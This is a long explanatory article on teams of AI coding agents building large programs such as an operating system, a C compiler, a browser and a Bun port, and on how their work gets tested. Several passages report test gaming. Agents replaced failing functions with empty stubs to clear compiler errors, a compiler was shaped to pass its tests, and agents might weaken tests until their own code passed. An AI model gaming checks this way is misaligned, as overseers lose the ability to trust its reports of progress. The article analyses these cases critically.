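The second team was about nine times as fast, but the teams differed in more than how their agents were organised. The second team also had a better model and many more agents, and it started with definitions, milestones and lemmas that the first team had needed time to work out. Any of these could explain much of the saving in tokens, and better milestones alone could make a proof shorter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their case studies, where both the models and the harness differed from those of an earlier project. They write that separating the two effects would require keeping the model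 fixed and changing only the harness.

Still, the earlier agents failed until they had Prove2Me, a platform built for the purpose, while the later ones succeeded with general tools. The database, the better model and the ready-made milestones were together enough to replace the platform. This is encouraging for an operating system, because a database and a version-control tool work for any kind of code, while Prove2Me works only for Lean.

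### What carries over to an operating system

Anthropic has not said that the operating system agents used the same harness. It would be a natural choice, since both teams had about 1,000 agents and ran on some version of Fable 5.2. Its separate sandboxes, branch for each agent, shared database and lead agent would all suit the task.

The limit on a shared machine would matter at least as much. An agent that tests a kernel must run an emulator as well as a compiler. Twinkle's emulated computer had 128 megabytes of memory, so a thousand copies would take about 128 gigabytes before the agents compiled anything. An emulated computer that can run a windowed system with a network connection would probably need more.

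The Fermat agents had a list of milestones from a proof that mathematicians had studied for 30 years, but the operating system's lead probably had to make its own list, unless the engineer's request contained one. This difference may matter less than it seems, because textbooks describe the parts of an operating system and the usual order for building them, and Fable 5 worked out a sensible order for a kernel without help. It is harder to define interfaces that will still work once all the pieces exist.

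The grader makes a bigger difference. If Lean accepts proofs of B and C, and a proof of A that assumes B and C, then A is proved. Once B is proved, an agent can forget about it, because nothing another agent does later can make it false. This lets hundreds of agents work separately and still produce one correct result.

Parts of an operating system don't combine as reliably as Lean proofs. A memory manager and a disk driver can each pass every test and still destroy data when they run together. For example, the memory manager might take back a page from a program that has just closed while the drive is still copying a file into that page. If another program then receives the page, the drive overwrites its data. This happens because the two parts depend on an assumption about timing that neither agent wrote down. A Lean statement contains everything that later proofs may rely on, but a driver's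 interface usually lists only the inputs, the outputs and perhaps the errors.

Temporary stand-ins for unfinished code carry a similar risk. In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a missing proof, and anyone can check whether a finished theorem still depends on one. Ordinary code has no such mark unless the developers add it. An agent working on the window system might write a login function that accepts any password, to get past the login screen during tests. If nobody replaces the function, a demonstration of the finished system would not reveal the problem, because the person giving it would type the correct password.

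Lean's checks can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean, in stable versions up to 4.33.1, accept a very short false proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and Anthropic had also run its first proof through two independent checkers.

A more lasting limit is that Lean can't check whether a statement means what its writer intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, people therefore read the main definitions and statements of each project and leave the thousands of smaller lemmas to Lean. An operating system's interfaces and tests deserve the same attention, because if the lead gets one wrong, every agent that relies on it will build the mistake into its own part.

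### Keeping the run going

An agent rarely works on a large project in one unbroken conversation. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, or about 125 each. Even if each agent worked without a break, its sessions averaged less than three hours.

Each new session starts with an empty context window, so the agent reads the plan, its task and the latest notes, then looks at the current code before continuing. The notes need to include what didn't work. In the Fable 5 project, for example, an agent found that the v86 emulator can't handle a certain kind of error on a 64-bit kernel. A note about this can save the next session from spending hours on the same crash.

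*FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for turning mathematical literature into Lean, applies the same idea to single theorems that need tens of thousands of lines. One agent tries to prove a statement. If the statement is too hard, a second agent splits it into smaller ones, and the first tries again. A graph records every split and every success, so progress carries over between agent runs even though no agent remembers the earlier ones.

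Good notes don't help if the model stops working. According to Anthropic's guide for customers, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before a long task is done. It may finish with a list of what remains, offer to continue, or give up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. In a chat, the user can just type "go on", but during an unattended run that lasts days, there may be nobody to do so.

The guide's main remedy for early stopping is to add a passage to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The suggested text begins, "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for." The model stops early more often at low or medium effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks. Anthropic recommends high effort for long unattended runs and suggests low effort for fast subagents. A large team might run its lead at high effort and many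 subagents at low effort, and add the passage for the agents most likely to stop early.

The harness can also send reminders while the model works. The lead received 19 in the second Fermat run, an average of about one every hour and a half. At that rate, it would receive nearly 130 in an eight-day run. The harness has to add these messages at the end of the conversation. According to the guide, Fable 5.2's interface may reject the next request if a developer changes earlier instructions partway through.

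A stricter method is to put the model in an outer loop that checks the result and sends it back to work until a condition holds. In *Build self-improving agent system with Fable 5 in 14 steps*, movez quotes Anthropic's engineers as recommending such loops over direct steering, so that the model can correct itself from feedback and manage its own context through memory. For the Fermat team, the condition could be that the grader had accepted all 60 statements. For an operating system, it could be that a set of tests passes, but weak tests would end the loop too early.

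A lead that stops early does more damage than a subagent that does. A subagent's stop delays its own task and perhaps a few that depend on it. When the lead stops, the other agents can continue with the tasks already on the list, but nobody adds new ones or settles disagreements about interfaces, and more and more agents run out of work.

With so many agents, crashes are routine as well. Even if each agent fails only once in 1,000 hours, a team of 1,000 averages one failure an hour, or 192 in eight days. A failed agent may leave its task marked as claimed when nobody is working on it. A common solution is to let claims expire unless the agent renews them. A replacement can then continue from the failed agent's branch, which still has the earlier work if the agent saved it regularly.

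Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes agent teams as experimental, with known limitations in resuming sessions, coordinating tasks and shutting down. Fable 5.2 also tends to start more subagents than a task needs, according to the prompting guide. But Anthropic reports on its product page that the model could coordinate hundreds of subagents in its tests, and even more than a thousand.

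A person or a model also has to decide when the work is finished. The Fermat team was done when it had proofs of all 60 statements, but a prototype operating system has no natural end, since the agents could always add another driver or fix another fault. The eight days may have been a limit the engineer set in advance, the time Fable 5.2 needed to meet a list of requirements, or the point at which the engineer was satisfied with the result.

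## How can agents check that an operating system works?

An agent that works alone for days needs a way to detect its mistakes. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each depending on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It will get all 100 right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If tests catch nine in ten mistakes, and the agent fixes those before moving on, the figure rises to about 90%.

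Agents can rely on tests only if the tests measure the right thing. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports putting most of the effort on the 16-agent compiler project into tests and feedback. Carlini argues that the program that checks the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini set up and strictly enforced continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change.

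Good feedback is harder to get from an operating system than from a compiler. When an ordinary program crashes, the operating system can record where it happened, but when a kernel crashes, there may be no working software left to do this. Some faults occur only when two events coincide, so they can disappear when the agent repeats the test. Others appear only on real hardware.

Punto Informatico mentions testing and review by the Fable 5.2 agents but doesn't describe the tests or their results. The agents probably used an emulator, screenshots and repeated starts, since developers commonly test new systems this way.

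### Unit tests and text logs

The quickest check is a unit test, which runs one small part of the code alone on an ordinary computer. For example, an agent can request and release blocks from the file system's map of free blocks thousands of times, and confirm that it never receives a block that is already in use. This takes seconds, and a failure narrows the search to a few lines of code. But no interrupts arrive during such a test, and no drive writes into memory. Code that operates hardware has to be tested with a simulated device, which behaves only as its author expected the real one to behave.

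The next check is to start the whole kernel in an emulator such as QEMU, which can save the kernel's serial output to a text file. If the kernel tests itself as it starts and prints each result, an agent can read how far it got. This catches faults in how the parts fit together, such as a scheduler that starts before the timer is ready. It misses faults that depend on how real devices behave, and a kernel that freezes early may leave an empty log.

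Long test output fills an agent's context window, so Carlini recommends that tests print a few lines at most, save the details in a file, and put the word ERROR on the same line as the reason so that an agent can search for it. Claude also can't tell how much time is passing and may spend hours on tests, so Carlini's harness had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, which let it tell when a change had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that the team still covered everything.

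### The 38-minute kernel

The best documented small case is the kernel that Fable 5 wrote for Matt Suiche, who works on AI agents for security. Suiche asked for a version of the Windows NT kernel in the programming language Rust. Two blog posts under Suiche's name describe the run almost minute by minute. They are narrated by an AI that calls Suiche "my human".

Fable 5 started from an empty project at 13:35 and listed seven tasks in order of dependency, from setting up the files, through interrupts, memory and the scheduler, to starting the kernel in QEMU. By 14:13 it had written about 5,100 lines in 27 files and fixed two concurrency bugs, which are faults in how simultaneous activities affect one another.

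It found one at 13:57. After handling an interrupt, the kernel has to send a completion signal to the interrupt controller, the hardware that delivers interrupts. Fable 5's code could switch to another thread (a separate sequence of instructions) before sending the signal. The controller would then have held back further interrupts, and the machine could have frozen.

The other bug, at 14:05, was the interrupt-level fault that made one unit test in twelve fail. The shared copy of the interrupt level was in the code that imitated the processor so that the tests could run on an ordinary computer. The failed test had therefore exposed a fault in the test code, and the kernel might have started without the repair.

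Suiche's second post credits unit tests with catching both bugs. The first post, *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, mentions a test run only for the interrupt-level bug and suggests that the model noticed the other by reading the code. If so, no test protected against that bug, and a less careful reading would have missed it.

The posts also differ on how many times Fable 5 started the kernel. According to the second post, it did so once, at about 14:10, and the kernel passed all 14 of its self-tests. According to the first, the model also started the release build, which the compiler optimises for speed, because optimisation can expose hidden faults. That makes at least two starts. Each took about eight seconds, so lack of time did not prevent more.

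Over three hours later, the test script reported a timeout with an empty log, as if the kernel had crashed immediately. Fable 5 traced the problem to the script, which ran QEMU in the background. When QEMU tried to change the terminal's settings, the computer suspended it, and the test ended at the script's 60-second limit. An agent that blamed the kernel for the empty log could have spent hours looking for a fault in a working kernel.

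According to the posts, the kernel couldn't load or run any outside program at the end of the 38 minutes, and its threads existed only to run its own tests. It was also much smaller than the Windows kernel, which has millions of lines. Nobody had fuzzed it (fed it large amounts of random input), and Suiche's second post concludes that "it is not ready to trust". When asked what to do next, Fable 5 proposed two stricter tools. Loom systematically tries the different orders in which threads can run, and Miri detects operations that the Rust language leaves undefined, even when they happen to work in an emulator.

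### Screenshots

An agent can check for visual problems, such as a window that covers the login button, by having the emulator save a picture of the screen and looking at it. A text log is of little use for this. Fable 5 did something similar on a real screen when Willison asked about the stray scrollbar. It opened a small test page in Safari and ran a script to find that window among the others. An agent can also send the emulator key presses and mouse movements, so it could log in, type a sentence and compare the pictures from before and after.

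Agents can use screenshots to find overlapping windows, unreadable text and keys that produce the wrong letter. Screenshots don't show flicker that happens between one picture and the next, and a message that a file has been saved looks the same whether or not the data reached the disk.

The agent can also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark in which models operate a computer through its screen. If a click has no effect, the agent may have missed the button, so it should try again before it reports a bug.

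### How many clean starts are enough?

If a timing fault makes one start in 200 fail, 50 starts in a row will all succeed about 78% of the time (0.995^50), so an agent that tried 50 times would usually conclude that nothing was wrong. With the two starts reported for Suiche's kernel, such a fault would go unnoticed 99% of the time.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the agent needs n starts, where 0.995^n = 0.05. That gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or about 600. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the probability of failure. At eight seconds each, 600 starts take 80 minutes in one emulator but under a minute in 100 emulators at once, so a large team is well suited to this job.

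Agents need to test repairs just as carefully. If an agent sees the fault once, changes some code and then gets 50 clean starts, it has little evidence that the change worked, because the chance of that result would be 78% even if the change did nothing.

It often helps to make the fault more frequent first. For example, if a scheduler fails once in a million switches between programs, an eight-second startup at 1,000 switches per second has less than a 1% chance of showing the fault. A stress test that forced 100,000 switches per second would trigger the fault every ten seconds on average.

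These figures are valid only if the starts are independent. An emulator that begins with the same files and receives the same input may go through nearly the same sequence of events each time, in which case 600 starts test little more than one. To make the starts differ, agents can vary the number of processor cores, the amount of memory and the delays of the emulated devices.

One successful check in a proof checker such as Lean covers every case, including those nobody has tried. By contrast, a fault that affects one start in 1,000 has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 600 starts.

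In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Punto Informatico mentions no such proof for the Fable 5.2 system.

### Tests on the laptop

On the laptop, the agents would discover that the real firmware arranges memory differently from the emulator's, or that the drive takes longer to start. But agents can't press a power button, so they would need a remote power switch, a device that imitates a keyboard, a camera pointed at the screen and a way to load each new version. Without such equipment, an engineer would have to run every test and report the result, which would be a lot of human help over eight days. Anthropic hasn't said which arrangement it used.

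At three minutes per test, a single laptop could run only 3,840 tests in eight days, fewer than four for each of 1,000 agents. The team would probably have reserved it for versions that already worked in the emulator.

The system reportedly started on a laptop, which rules out many faults in the boot loader and the basic drivers, at least on that model. Without the number of attempts, this is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed every other time could still start for a video.

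### Review by other agents

A reviewer can find faults by reading the code, including ones that no test has triggered, such as two events that might clash or a system call that doesn't check an address.

The main reason to have a separate agent check the code is that the context window of the agent that wrote it contains the reasoning behind it, including any wrong assumptions. A new agent can start with just the requirements and the code. This can help even when both agents use the same model. During the first Fermat proof, one agent planned an argument around a false claim about denominators. Another agent pointed out the mistake, and Anthropic's timeline shows that the first agent checked the objection, agreed and dropped the plan.

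Reviewers can also have different instructions. Carlini asked one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design as a Rust developer would. *notes from an autonomous build*, a blog post about a roughly two-day project, describes a stricter separation of roles. One Fable session directed the other agents but never edited a file or ran a build. It judged their results against criteria written before any of them started, so no agent could lower the standard to fit its own work.

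It is hard to quantify how much reviewers help, because Carlini doesn't count the faults the critics found, and Anthropic says only that checks before the work began caught "several" false statements in the Fermat project. A team could measure this by planting 100 known faults in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewers found.

Agents also have to fix the faults they find. Anthropic's prompting guide warns that Fable 5.2 may report nearby problems without fixing them, and suggests telling the agent who owns the code. In a large team, the lead has to assign every reported fault to someone, or it may go unfixed.

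### Errors that all the agents share

When one model writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both. Many drives report that a write is finished while the data is still in temporary memory, which is erased if the drive loses power. The driver has to send a separate flush command to make the data safe. An agent that doesn't know this will leave the command out, and will test the driver by saving a file, restarting the laptop and opening the file again. The test passes because the drive never lost power. A reviewer that doesn't know about the flush command either will approve both the driver and the test.

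Adding reviewers does little to catch errors that every copy of the model misses. Suppose the code has 1,000 faults and each reviewer misses 30% of them. If the misses were independent, five reviewers would leave two or three faults (1,000 × 0.3^5). But if no copy of the model would recognise 100 of the faults, at least 100 remain however many copies review the code.

Nobody has published a measurement of this shared blind spot for Fable 5.2. The experiment in which 18 of 30 agents picked the same branch name shows that copies of a model can make the same choice, though a name is much simpler than a bug. In the same report, Anthropic warns that small quirks of individual agents might compound across a group. It also says agents are susceptible to reward hacking, meaning satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. An agent could do this by weakening a test until its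 code passed.

Code can also pass sound tests and still be poor. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes a benchmark that the software company Cognition built because existing ones gave high scores to code that passed tests but wasn't good enough for a real project. Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part of the benchmark, against about 10% for an earlier Opus model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, apparently a newer version of the benchmark. That is a large improvement, but the code is still far from good enough for an engineer to accept without reading it.

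Agents can also check the tests themselves. Anthropic claims on its product page that Fable 5.2 sets up controls during long runs and points out any result it can't repeat. A control for the disk test could be to break the driver on purpose and confirm that the test fails. This exposes a test that can never fail, but it doesn't reveal tests that nobody thought to write, such as one that cuts the power.

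Using software that the agents didn't write is a better protection. Carlini's agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, because they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and had the agents' compiler handle the rest. If the resulting Linux worked, the problem files were among those GCC had compiled. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by giving some of their compiler's files back to GCC. Some pairs of files failed only when the agents' compiler handled both, so finding them took further searching.

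Agents can check parts of an operating system against existing software. If it stores files in a standard format, they can read the disk from Linux and see whether the contents are correct. If it has its own encryption code, they can connect it to an existing server, which will refuse the connection if the calculations are wrong.

Suiche's kernel was later tested this way. It ran three small Microsoft programs, sort.exe, choice.exe and where.exe, from start to finish. The Windows command prompt, cmd.exe, loaded and exited normally but couldn't yet carry out arbitrary commands. Microsoft had written these programs for its own kernel, so the models couldn't adjust them to suit the new one.

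## How does it compare with other large programs written by AI agents?

Like Suiche's kernel, other large programs by AI agents have had to meet outside standards. Developers can test a C compiler by trying to build Linux with it, and a port (a version of an existing program in another language) by running the original's tests. The projects differ greatly in how demanding these standards were and in how much outsiders could check.

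### A C compiler by 16 agents

In early 2026, Carlini asked 16 agents to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. The agents ran on Opus 4.6, had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. Carlini specified parts of the design but not how to implement them. The project had no lead agent. Each agent usually picked whatever seemed the next obvious problem and claimed it by creating a text file.

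In two weeks, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three families of processors. It also compiles the database SQLite and the game DOOM, and passes about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini also describes the compiler's gaps. When Linux starts on a PC, one early stage needs 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage. The demonstration video was made using GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run. Even with all its optimisations on, the agents' compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed.

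Carlini had set the same task for earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Because the task stayed the same, much of the improvement probably came from the models, though Carlini may have improved the harness too.

Carlini published the source code, so experts could read it. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, compared the code to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner also found design choices that seemed to aim at passing tests, where a person would have looked for a more general solution. A demonstration could not have revealed this, because the compiler passes the tests.

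### A web browser by about 2,000 agents

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, announced a larger experiment on 14 January 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser, FastRender, for close to a week and written over a million lines of code.

Lin's first teams had no leader. Twenty agents shared a task file and had to lock it before changing it, so they spent most of their time waiting and did only as much work as two or three agents could. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final version, in which a root planner is responsible for the whole project and hands parts of it to subplanners. This is the same structure as a lead agent with several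 levels of subagents, under different names.

About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, around 300 on each large machine, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), a summary of an interview with Lin. The agents could read the official web standards, and they compared screenshots of their pages with reference pictures. Lin could stop a run but not steer it. Cursor did not publish the cost in dollars, but a screen from the interview shows that one group of agents working on page styles had apparently read 12.9 billion tokens and written 514 million after 46 hours.

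On 16 January, the developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code didn't compile. One attempt ended with 34 errors, and a search through the last 100 changes found no version that compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided no build instructions and no version known to work.

Others objected to the phrase "from scratch". On the forum Hacker News, nindalf quoted Cursor's chief executive as saying that the project had more than three million lines of code and a rendering engine written from scratch. But its list of libraries included html5ever and cssparser, which come from Servo, an existing browser engine.

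Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied on the forum that the harness could leave the code incomplete for a time, but the agents would bring it back to a working state, and that a newer version fixed the builds. Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and had begun removing many of them. But Lin denied that the agents had only combined existing libraries, saying they were developing the JavaScript engine, most of the page layout and much else within the project.

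The newer version partly worked. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, built it on a Mac and opened Google's home page and a personal blog. Both were readable but had visible mistakes, such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off. Lin told Willison that the agents had disabled it while they were still writing the engine. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes chief executive Michael Truell as saying that the browser "kind of works", which seems fair for this version.

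Lin later explained the decision to let agents merge code with small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. When every change had to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the team, because many agents would try to fix it at once and overwrite one another's work. Tolerating small errors makes sense for a team of thousands, but the code then needs a final round of repairs before publication.

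Lin also blamed the borrowed libraries on the instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents had to write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which solved the problem. It is unknown whether the request for the Fable 5.2 operating system included such a list.

Servo developer Gregory Terzian, who posts as polyglotfacto, criticized the design, arguing that an expert in web standards should have drafted the architecture instead of an agent. Lin's account partly supports this. An early version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin attributed the failure to the initial specification.

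### VibeOS and Vib-OS

One person made VibeOS in about a month, or roughly two weeks without breaks. According to *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code*, the developer wrote no code and had no background in systems programming, but divided the work into small steps and watched for mistakes. Claude sometimes forgot the scope of the project, or even what it was about. The developer had it read logs of earlier sessions, partly to remind it and partly because the developer thought the logs would impress it into working harder.

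VibeOS has a code editor, a C compiler, Python and a music player. But on the Raspberry Pi it has drivers only for USB and the SD card, so networking works only in an emulator. The developer couldn't get Wi-Fi or the graphics chip to work. VibeOS also has no memory protection or system calls.

Vib-OS, a different project, had more visible faults. PC Gamer's *This vibe-coded operating system looks like a nightmarish version* recounts how tirimid, who tests unusual operating systems against a list of nine tasks, needed over an hour to start it. The windows and a basic text editor more or less worked. But there was no apparent way to connect to the internet, the "browser" was for viewing pictures, the "New Folder" button did nothing, and the icons for files and settings opened the same window. Programs updated only when the user clicked on them, so the clock jumped forward.

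Vib-OS's developers advertised support for DOOM and Python, but tirimid could get neither to work. The published accounts of the Fable 5.2 system consist mostly of a similar list of features. These may all work well, but someone would have to use them to confirm it.

### Ports of existing programs

Agents that port a program can check the original to see what each part should do, and they inherit its tests. The best documented example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to get rid of recurring memory faults, many of which Rust's compiler detects.

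Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began disrupting one another's work with Git commands, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. Two reviewers checked each change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

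The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours. They then worked through Bun's tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks on Linux. Every test passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the port, and Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

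The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a check that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but the Rust compiler removes it from the released version. That code included a step the program needed, so test builds worked but the released version failed.

The tokens cost around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed", which is a good result for a port. Sumner works for Anthropic, but millions of people download Bun each month, so serious faults would be hard to hide.

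Gergely's outside assessment, *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists three conditions for repeating the rewrite's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. A team that starts from scratch can meet only the third condition at the outset, because it has no existing code or test suite.

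GitHub worked more slowly on the software that runs its Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents helped port it to about 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for merging), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). During the port, the old and new code worked together, people reviewed the work, and GitHub kept releasing new versions.

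Sumner had rejected this gradual approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the two halves, but it let GitHub's users find faults in one part before the next one changed. Even so, 128 pull requests for 800,000 lines averages over 6,000 lines each, which is a lot for a person to read carefully. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, but that sum excludes everyone's pay.

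### A game that agents keep changing

Agents can also maintain a program while people use it. In October, Willison (2026) described Spawn, an online multiplayer game in which players change the game world by asking for things. Willison asked for a castle and a dragon, then flew the dragon around the castle.

Jacob Sansbury, describing how the company is building Spawn, says a large team of Fable agents changes the live game and releases a new version every hour. About 60% of the work starts from an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. The game's own AI character files some of the reports. A player who hits a bug usually gets a fix within an hour and a message in the same chat.

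The company spends over $3 million a month on tokens, which Sansbury says is 30 times its payroll. That implies a payroll of about $100,000 a month, so very few people can be checking the agents' work. The company relies on reversing mistakes quickly. It can undo a broken change in 30 seconds, and it breaks things on purpose to test recovery.

This approach suits a game, where an hour of problems annoys players but does little lasting damage. Willison had trouble imagining it for software with higher stakes. An operating system is a harder case because a faulty file system can destroy documents, and restoring the old code doesn't bring them back.

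### Operating systems written by people

In 2018, Andreas Kling began SerenityOS, an operating system with its own kernel and a 1990s look. Within about a year, it had windows, networking and the beginnings of a web browser. Adafruit's *SerenityOS*, a guide to building and running the system, shows a later version with a working browser, games, a piano and a viewer for 3D files, but warns that things may not work perfectly. Many volunteers had contributed by then.

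Redox, a system written in Rust, has taken even longer. Jeremy Soller started it in 2015, and nine years later it had reached version 0.9. It has its own kernel, file system and windowed desktop.

In eight days, the Fable 5.2 agents built a system with a list of parts similar to that of SerenityOS after about a year. But calendar time exaggerates the difference. If 1,000 agents worked throughout, they worked 192,000 hours, which is about 96 years of full-time work for one person. Kling and Soller also had to make systems that strangers could install and improve, which takes much longer than making a prototype.

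### Why lines of code are a poor measure

Line counts depend on the date and on whether they include comments, tests and borrowed code. Estimates of the Cursor browser's size ranged from over one million lines to more than three million within a few weeks. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The port to Rust added just over a million lines, although Bun does nearly the same things in both languages. At the time of Sumner's post, the Rust code had about 780,000 lines.

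A higher line count can also mean worse code, since models often write functions that the project already has. After criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days building a browser with a single agent. The browser has 20,000 lines of code and uses no outside Rust libraries, and Willison (2026) found that it displayed a blog correctly apart from a missing picture. It was less ambitious than Cursor's browser, FastRender, which was meant to have its own JavaScript engine, but it handled basic pages with about one-eightieth of the 1.6 million lines that Willison gives for FastRender.

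Line counts also don't measure the work that went into a program. Carlini's agents wrote 140 million tokens to produce 100,000 lines, or 1,400 tokens per line. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens long, so more than 99% of what they wrote was reasoning, commands, notes and code that they later replaced.

Knowing which outside programs and tests a piece of software can handle, and how often it fails in use, is more useful than knowing its line count. For the Fable 5.2 system, that information could include test results or a list of supported laptops.

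### What is new in the Fable 5.2 case

A dash in this table means that the published accounts give no figure.

| Project | Agents | Time | Lines | Token cost | Main test | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | $20,000 | test suites, building Linux | competent, but shaped by its tests |
| Cursor browser | about 2,000 at peak | 1 week | over 1 million | – | compiler, screenshots | didn't compile at first, later usable |
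| VibeOS | Claude Code, one person | 1 month | – | – | use on a Raspberry Pi | – |
| Vib-OS | Claude | – | – | – | – | many features didn't work |
| Bun port | 64 | 11 days | 780,000 | $165,000 | Bun's existing tests | in wide use |
| Copilot port | – | 14.5 weeks | 800,000 | $120,000 | automated tests, human review | – |
| Spawn | a large team | ongoing | – | $3 million a month | errors and reports from live use | playable |
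| Fable 5.2 system | over 1,000 | 8 days | – | – | – | none |

Projects have used this many agents before. Cursor ran about 2,000 at once in January, and Martin and colleagues used 1,000 for the second Fermat proof. Carlini's agents worked for longer than eight days, and Claude had already written VibeOS, an operating system that starts on real hardware.

Fable 5.2 directed the other agents itself, and the team began with an empty folder and had to write code that could operate a laptop's hardware. That combination is new. VibeOS needed a person to divide up the work for a month, the Bun and Copilot agents had a finished program to imitate, and Carlini's had thousands of existing tests. Since the Fable 5.2 system booted, at least one version compiled and ran, which is more than outsiders could confirm about Cursor's browser when it first appeared.

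The Fable 5.2 operating system is also harder to check than the two earlier programs that teams of agents wrote from scratch. Carlini and Lin published their code, which let Lattner criticise the compiler's design and let embedding-shapes find the browser's build failures within two days. No comparable outside test of the Fable 5.2 system has appeared.

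## When is a large team worth more than one agent, and what does it cost?

Cursor ran about 2,000 agents to build a web browser, while embedding-shapes built a smaller one in three days with a single agent. A team can do more work in a week than one agent, but 1,000 agents are rarely close to 1,000 times as fast, and all of them use tokens.

### The limit on parallel work

Most jobs include some steps that have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on speed. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and N workers divide the rest evenly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

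S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 5% and N = 1,000, this is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. A team of 100 would be 17 times as fast as one agent, so the other 900 add very little. No team could be more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% takes the same time however many agents there are. For 1,000 agents to be 500 times as fast as one, the sequential share would have to be about 0.1%.

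The ten-task plan for a small operating system benefits much less from a team. One agent would need 124 hours and a team at least 72, so the team would be at most 1.7 times as fast. Smaller tasks and stand-ins for unfinished parts raise the speed-up, but some work must still be done in sequence, such as designing the interfaces, merging changes and testing on a single laptop.

A large team also loses time when it has to wait for a person. Anthropic says agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, close issues about ten times as fast as before, while the number of tasks the company takes on keeps rising. Because "adding more agents doesn't add judgment," progress then depends more and more on people to check the results.

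Making the sequential part faster can help more than adding agents. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that works up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If the agents doing the sequential 5% of the work used it, that part would take 2% of the time one agent at normal speed would need for the whole job, instead of 5%. A team of 1,000 agents would then be about 48 times as fast as that one agent. The bill would rise by only about 5%, because only the sequential part would cost double. The real gain would be smaller, since fast mode doesn't speed up compiling code or restarting a laptop.

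Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A lead with 1,000 agents might not finish a prototype much sooner than a lead with 100, but in the same eight days it could add more drivers to the prototype and test each part more thoroughly.

### What communication costs

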